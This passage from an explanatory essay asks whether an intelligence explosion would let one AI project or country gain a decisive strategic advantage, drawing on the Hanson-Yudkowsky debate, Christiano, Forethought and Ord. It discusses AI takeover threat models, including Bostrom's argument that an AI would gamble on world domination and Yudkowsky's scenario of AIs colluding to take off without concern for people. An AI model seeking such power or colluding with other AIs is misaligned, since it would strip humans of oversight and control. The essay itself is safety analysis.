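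Hanson doubted that one project could get far ahead of the others. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, which are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, long before most people had heard of them. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

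Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones. The small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a project that cut itself off from that community would lose more than it gained. On this view, growth spreads through the whole economy. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes the extreme version, in which a great many AI systems sell one another their improvements and none could undergo an intelligence explosion by itself.

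Yudkowsky answered in *Total Nano Domination* that Engelbart had depended on too many outsiders. Engelbart could improve his own software, but he had to buy chips and electricity from companies whose products he could not improve. A group with machines that built things atom by atom could make its own chips and solar cells, and use each improvement to make the next. Yudkowsky thought the danger was greater with AI, partly because AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade improvements.

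Events since then have supported Hanson on that last point. Most leading language models are variants of the same basic design, and developers learn from one another's methods. Yudkowsky had already moved some way towards Hanson's view by 2013, because chess programs had improved faster once their makers shared code. AI companies also still depend on outside suppliers for chips. But a software explosion could run for some time on chips a company already had, and its suppliers would then matter much less than Engelbart's did.

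### Whether the leader could stop everyone else

A project that is far ahead of its nearest rival may still be small compared with the rest of the world. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, Paul Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread before a small group can dominate with them. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Even a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. By the same arithmetic, a company that spent $100 billion a year would need about a hundredfold gain to outcompete everyone else.

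One reader objected that a project need not outproduce the whole world, since it could steal resources or defeat only the forces opposing it. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant AI company's assets than the company was to seize theirs. KatjaGrace added that an AI can be extremely capable without giving anyone a decisive advantage. Its copies might together outperform all of humanity while working for thousands of customers with different aims.

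Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how a country could become dominant without using force. If AI and robots could do all kinds of work, extra output would pay for extra workers, and larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. A country with more than half of world output could then outgrow all the others combined, but one with less than half would fall behind them if they traded among themselves. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar increase could take the American share to about 70 percent.

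Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to this argument. American AI would be worth most where it could direct workers and machines, and most of the world's factories are outside the US. If it helped German factories build better robots, the robots and much of the knowledge would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

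A single company would find it even harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought supposes that a company acquires $1 trillion of machines and factories, which then double every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. Forethought calls this plausible but unlikely, since the company would also need a near-monopoly on advanced AI and a government that did not intervene.

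Secrets might become easier to keep as an explosion went on. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that once AIs did all the research, no human employee would know anything worth leaking, and that better AI would protect the leader against hackers. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This reasoning applies only once people no longer do the research, and a rival that stole the model before then would have everything the model had learned.

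A slower explosion would give rivals more time to catch up but would not guarantee that they did. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes the common view that other projects would always be close behind and would form coalitions against the leader. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists factors that shorten or lengthen a lead. Spies, hackers and departing staff shorten it. A project that hoards its innovations keeps their benefits to itself, but it gives up sales and may run short of money. Large companies can lengthen their lead by lobbying for rules that keep competitors out.

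The last step of the argument assumes that a leader who could stop its rivals would do so. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and some prominent thinkers, including von Neumann, favoured a first strike before the Soviet Union could build its own. The government instead proposed international control, Stalin refused, and the Soviet Union soon became the second nuclear power. It is also unclear whether the American advantage was decisive. One of Grace's readers pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived losing a great deal of territory and industry in 1941 and 1942.

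Bostrom thought that an AI with such an advantage would be more likely to use it than a human group would be. Governments rarely gamble everything on a chance of world domination, and members of a conspiracy have to worry that others in the group will betray them. An AI might take the gamble, and if it acted as a single agent, it would have no factions.

A rival doesn't have to match the leader to survive. *The polarity problem*, a draft about power-seeking AI systems, starts from the natural thought that the first such system would suppress the others if they could not yet defend themselves. A country with nuclear weapons might be able to defend itself long after it had fallen behind in AI. It might also attack the leader's data centres before the gap became too large.

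### How close the rivals were in late 2026

The gaps between AI developers were short by the end of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the benchmark scores of downloadable models with those of the best closed models on public sale. Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six. In October, Epoch AI had found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Among the closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

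If an explosion took a year or more, gaps like these would allow several developers to enter it before the first had finished. We can infer much less from the gaps about who would still be close to the leader at the end. In the three-month example, the same delay makes the leader 1.8 or 31 times as capable as the follower, depending on the shape of the curve. With a six-month delay, the leader on the hyperbola is 61 times as capable at month 11.9.

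Models with equal benchmark scores can also differ in how well they do other work. When Epoch AI's staff graded the two closed models by hand on tasks from their own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka's comparison covers only models that the public can use, whereas a self-improvement loop would run on whatever models a developer had, released or not.

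The gap may be short partly because the leaders sell access to their best models, which lets rivals study those models and train their own systems on the answers. During an explosion, a leader might earn more by keeping its best model for research than by selling it, and its rivals would then have nothing new to copy. But the gap could shrink if a government forced the leader to share its work, or if a spy stole it.

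### When rivals share one explosion

Even rivals that keep pace with each other may not have separate explosions. Under the feeding rule, projects that keep exchanging improvements belong to the same explosion, and AI developers exchange a great deal by reading the same research and hiring one another's staff. Forethought gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, the announcement and its graph of the model's performance were enough to make similar systems much easier to build.

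Only some links of this kind merge two explosions. If two projects buy chips from the same factory, an earthquake there could interrupt both, but sharing a supplier doesn't let either project build on the other's gains. Sharing methods or copying answers does, as long as it continues after the explosion has begun.

The copying may also go only one way, from a leader to a follower. The follower has an explosion of its own if its progress would keep accelerating after the leader shut down. If its progress would drop back to an ordinary pace, it was only repeating the leader's explosion after a delay.

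Hanson's reason for expecting many winners is therefore also a reason to expect only one explosion, because if improvements spread as freely as he thought, the projects would all help improve one another. Yudkowsky considered a similar case in a comment under *Total Nano Domination*, in which several AI projects trade improvements, agree on a compromise and take off together, without any concern for people. The many AIs in that scenario would share a single loop of improvement.

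| How improvements spread | Likely winners | Number of explosions |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all, and one project is far ahead | One | One, or more if others start before the leader stops them |
| Freely among all projects | Many | One |
| Freely within two rival blocs, but not between them | Two, if neither can stop the other | Two |

Two explosions can run side by side to the end only if the rivals are close enough that neither can stop the other, but separate enough that neither contributes to the other's progress. These conditions are hard to meet together, since copying is one of the main ways rivals stay close. The most plausible case is a split between a group of countries led by the United States and another led by China. Each would have many researchers and factories, so the two could stay roughly level without sharing much. American export controls on AI chips have already moved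 the world a little in this direction.

### Whether different explosions would end in the same place

Explosions with no contact between them might still produce similar machines. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested that self-improving systems may converge on the same design. If there is one best way to build an intelligent system, any system that keeps replacing its own code with something better should get closer to it, whatever its original design.

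However, there may not be one best design. Different AI designs might suit different conditions, such as different tasks or chips, as the two biological systems for living on light do. Ord also questions whether all intelligence explosions would end at the same level. One might stop early because of a flaw in the system that began it, while another might go much further. Two systems with the same design could also have different goals, just as one chess program can play either white or black.

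Two explosions that led to the same endpoint would still be separate events, because they would have had different causes and happened on different machines. If the systems converged early, though, the explosions could merge before reaching that endpoint. Systems with the same design could use each other's improvements directly, and if their owners allowed this, the two self-improvement loops would become one.

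### What this means for preparation

If the first explosion gives its leader a decisive strategic advantage, nobody else may be able to correct a mistake in the leader's AI, so the safeguards would have to work the first time. If an explosion stalls without doing permanent harm, people can study what went wrong before the next one. Simultaneous explosions leave little time for this. In the three-month example, the follower's developers would have at most three months to learn from the leader's mistakes, and the leader might not tell them what had happened.

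Having several projects could make people safer or less safe. Suppose each project's safeguards have a 90 percent chance of working.

| What people need in order to be safe | One project | Five projects with unrelated flaws | Five projects with identical flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every project's safeguards must work | 90% | 59% | 90% |
| One project's safeguards must work | 90% | 99.999% | 90% |

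The first row applies if a single uncontrolled AI could do irreversible harm, and the second if one well-behaved AI could contain all the others. If the projects copied one another or converged on the same design, they might all have the same flaw, in which case the extra projects would make no difference in either row.

Yudkowsky thought partial success in making AIs care about people would be worth more with many AIs than with one. If one in a million cooperating AIs cared about people, people might get a millionth of the universe, which would still be enormous. With a single dominant AI, they would get everything or nothing. But he stressed that in either case, somebody would have to work out how to build an AI that cared about people before the explosion.

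Ord warns that if self-improvement makes each new model far more capable than the last, society may never see the moderately harmful systems from which it could have learned what to fix. The restrictions he lists include a limit on how much capability can rise each month and compulsory pauses at certain levels. A pause would give people time to correct safeguards before growth resumed. If there were several projects, the pause would have to cover all of them, or it would only change which one was in the lead.

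Some preparations have to come before any explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, which would leave institutions too little time for trial and error. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. Agreements to share power, for example, may be possible only before an explosion, while nobody knows who will lead.

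The paper also recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democratic countries. This would make it harder for one project to dominate the rest. It could also mean that more projects need working safeguards, so it is safest when combined with common standards for all of them.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend pushing for a slow takeoff where possible, because it would leave more time for safety work and would probably preserve more of the existing balance of power. But they think early safety research should concentrate on a fast takeoff, since much less work will get done in that case and each extra piece is likely to matter more. By the same reasoning, it makes sense to design safeguards as if there will be no second chance, because people will have more time to improve them if there is one.
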